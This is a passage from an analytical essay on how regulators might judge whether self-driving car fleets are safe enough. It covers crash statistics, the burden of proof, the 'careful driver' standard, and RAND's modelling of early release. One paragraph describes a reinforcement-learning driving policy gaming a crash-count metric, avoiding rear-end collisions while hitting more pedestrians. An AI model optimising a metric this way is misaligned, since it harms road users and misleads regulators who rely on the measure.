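| No crashes that are the car's fault | 12 against 0 | Fail |
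| Absence of unreasonable risk | One known fault that keeps causing crashes | Probably fail |

The fleet fails on positive risk balance because a trip that used to take one mile of driving now takes two. The fleet's 100 million miles replaced only 50 million human miles, over which average drivers would have had 200 injury crashes. The same fleet would look 45% safer in a comparison of crashes per mile.

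Some of the failures are less clear than others. With 220 crashes, the 95% interval for the true average runs from about 192 to 251, so the fleet might be slightly safer than the careful drivers. A threshold therefore also needs a rule for who has the burden of proof, since this fleet fails if the company has to prove that its car is safe but stays on the road if the regulator has to prove that it is dangerous.

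The careful driver is also hard to define. If careful drivers crash 40% less often than average instead of 50%, they would have had 240 crashes and the fleet would pass. Nobody has good data on which figure is right. Guidance proposed in July 2026 leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply the idea and does not presume that any method is better, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. A company could choose a definition that makes its fleet look safer, and an assessor would need to challenge it.

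Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) write that lawmakers can make "safe enough" more concrete either by setting metrics and checklists or by defining safety and risk clearly and leaving the method open. The UN rules mostly take the second approach. Metrics alone would not solve the problem, because an RL policy can learn to improve whatever is measured. If the threshold is total injury crashes and a company builds this into the reward, a policy that avoids 50 rear-end collisions but hits 20 more pedestrians would score better.

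A stricter threshold should also raise the crash penalty in the reward. Matching a driver who crashes half as often as average requires twice the penalty calculated earlier, or about 196,000 when a 5-kilometre trip earns 1 point. A company that promises a regulator careful driving but trains with a penalty of 10 would need to justify the difference, even if its policy does well in tests.

Waymo's real record on city streets would pass every comparison with human drivers in the table. California's freeway ban was closer to a finding of unreasonable risk, because the state acted on a specific fault that Waymo had failed to fix.

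The Scottish Law Commission and its counterpart asked the public to choose between three standards of safety, those of a careful and competent driver, a driver who never causes an accident, and the average driver. Some respondents considered all three too low. Others worried about who would bear the risk, or whether anyone could measure the standard. Requiring a car never to cause an accident would keep it off the road even if it prevented a thousand deaths for each one it caused.

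### The case for releasing early

Each year of delay also leads to more deaths, because human drivers keep crashing. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and Groves of RAND compared releasing driverless cars when they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives in the long term in every scenario they modelled, and more than half a million more in many of them.

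About 40,000 people a year die on American roads. If driverless cars do a tenth of the driving and are 10% safer than human drivers, they prevent roughly 400 deaths a year, or 2,000 over five years. Waiting five years for a car that is 75% safer gives up those 2,000 lives. If early release also brings the better car forward by a year, the total saved rises to about 4,600.

Loss of trust could reverse this result. If early crashes provoked a backlash that kept the better cars off the road for five years after they were ready, the delay would lead to 15,000 deaths that the cars would have prevented, at 3,000 a year. Early release is then worthwhile only if the chance of such a backlash is below about 13%, or below about 31% if early release also speeds up development. A backlash may be limited, however. Uber and Cruise both lost their programmes after a single terrible crash, but Waymo kept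 expanding.

Another objection is that early release shifts risk from some people to others. A drunk driver who switches to a robotaxi becomes much safer, while a cyclist may face a new kind of danger without having agreed to it. Cyclists never agreed to share the road with drunk drivers either, so their lack of consent isn't a reason to reject a car that makes them safer too. But the possible shift in risk is a good reason to check each group's crash record separately. For small groups, such as wheelchair users, there may be too few crashes to tell whether the cars make them safer.

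The most serious problem is that nobody can be sure of a 10% improvement in advance. Showing a 10% reduction in deaths would take about 51 billion miles of driving by RAND's formula, and showing the same reduction in injuries would take about 720 million. A company could therefore easily release a car as slightly safer when it is slightly more dangerous.

A small release reduces that risk with little downside. If autonomous cars did a tenth of American driving and were 10% more dangerous than human drivers, they would cause about 400 extra deaths a year. A fleet doing a thousandth of the driving would cause about four, and would still cover 720 million miles in under three months. The argument for early release is therefore much stronger for a small fleet than for a large one.

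This is especially true of reinforcement learning, because a policy trained in simulation doesn't need a huge fleet to learn to drive. Real miles are useful mainly for showing where the simulator is wrong, and a small fleet can reveal the common errors. It will miss the rare ones, so the company still has to expand in steps, and a regulator could make each step depend on the results of the last.
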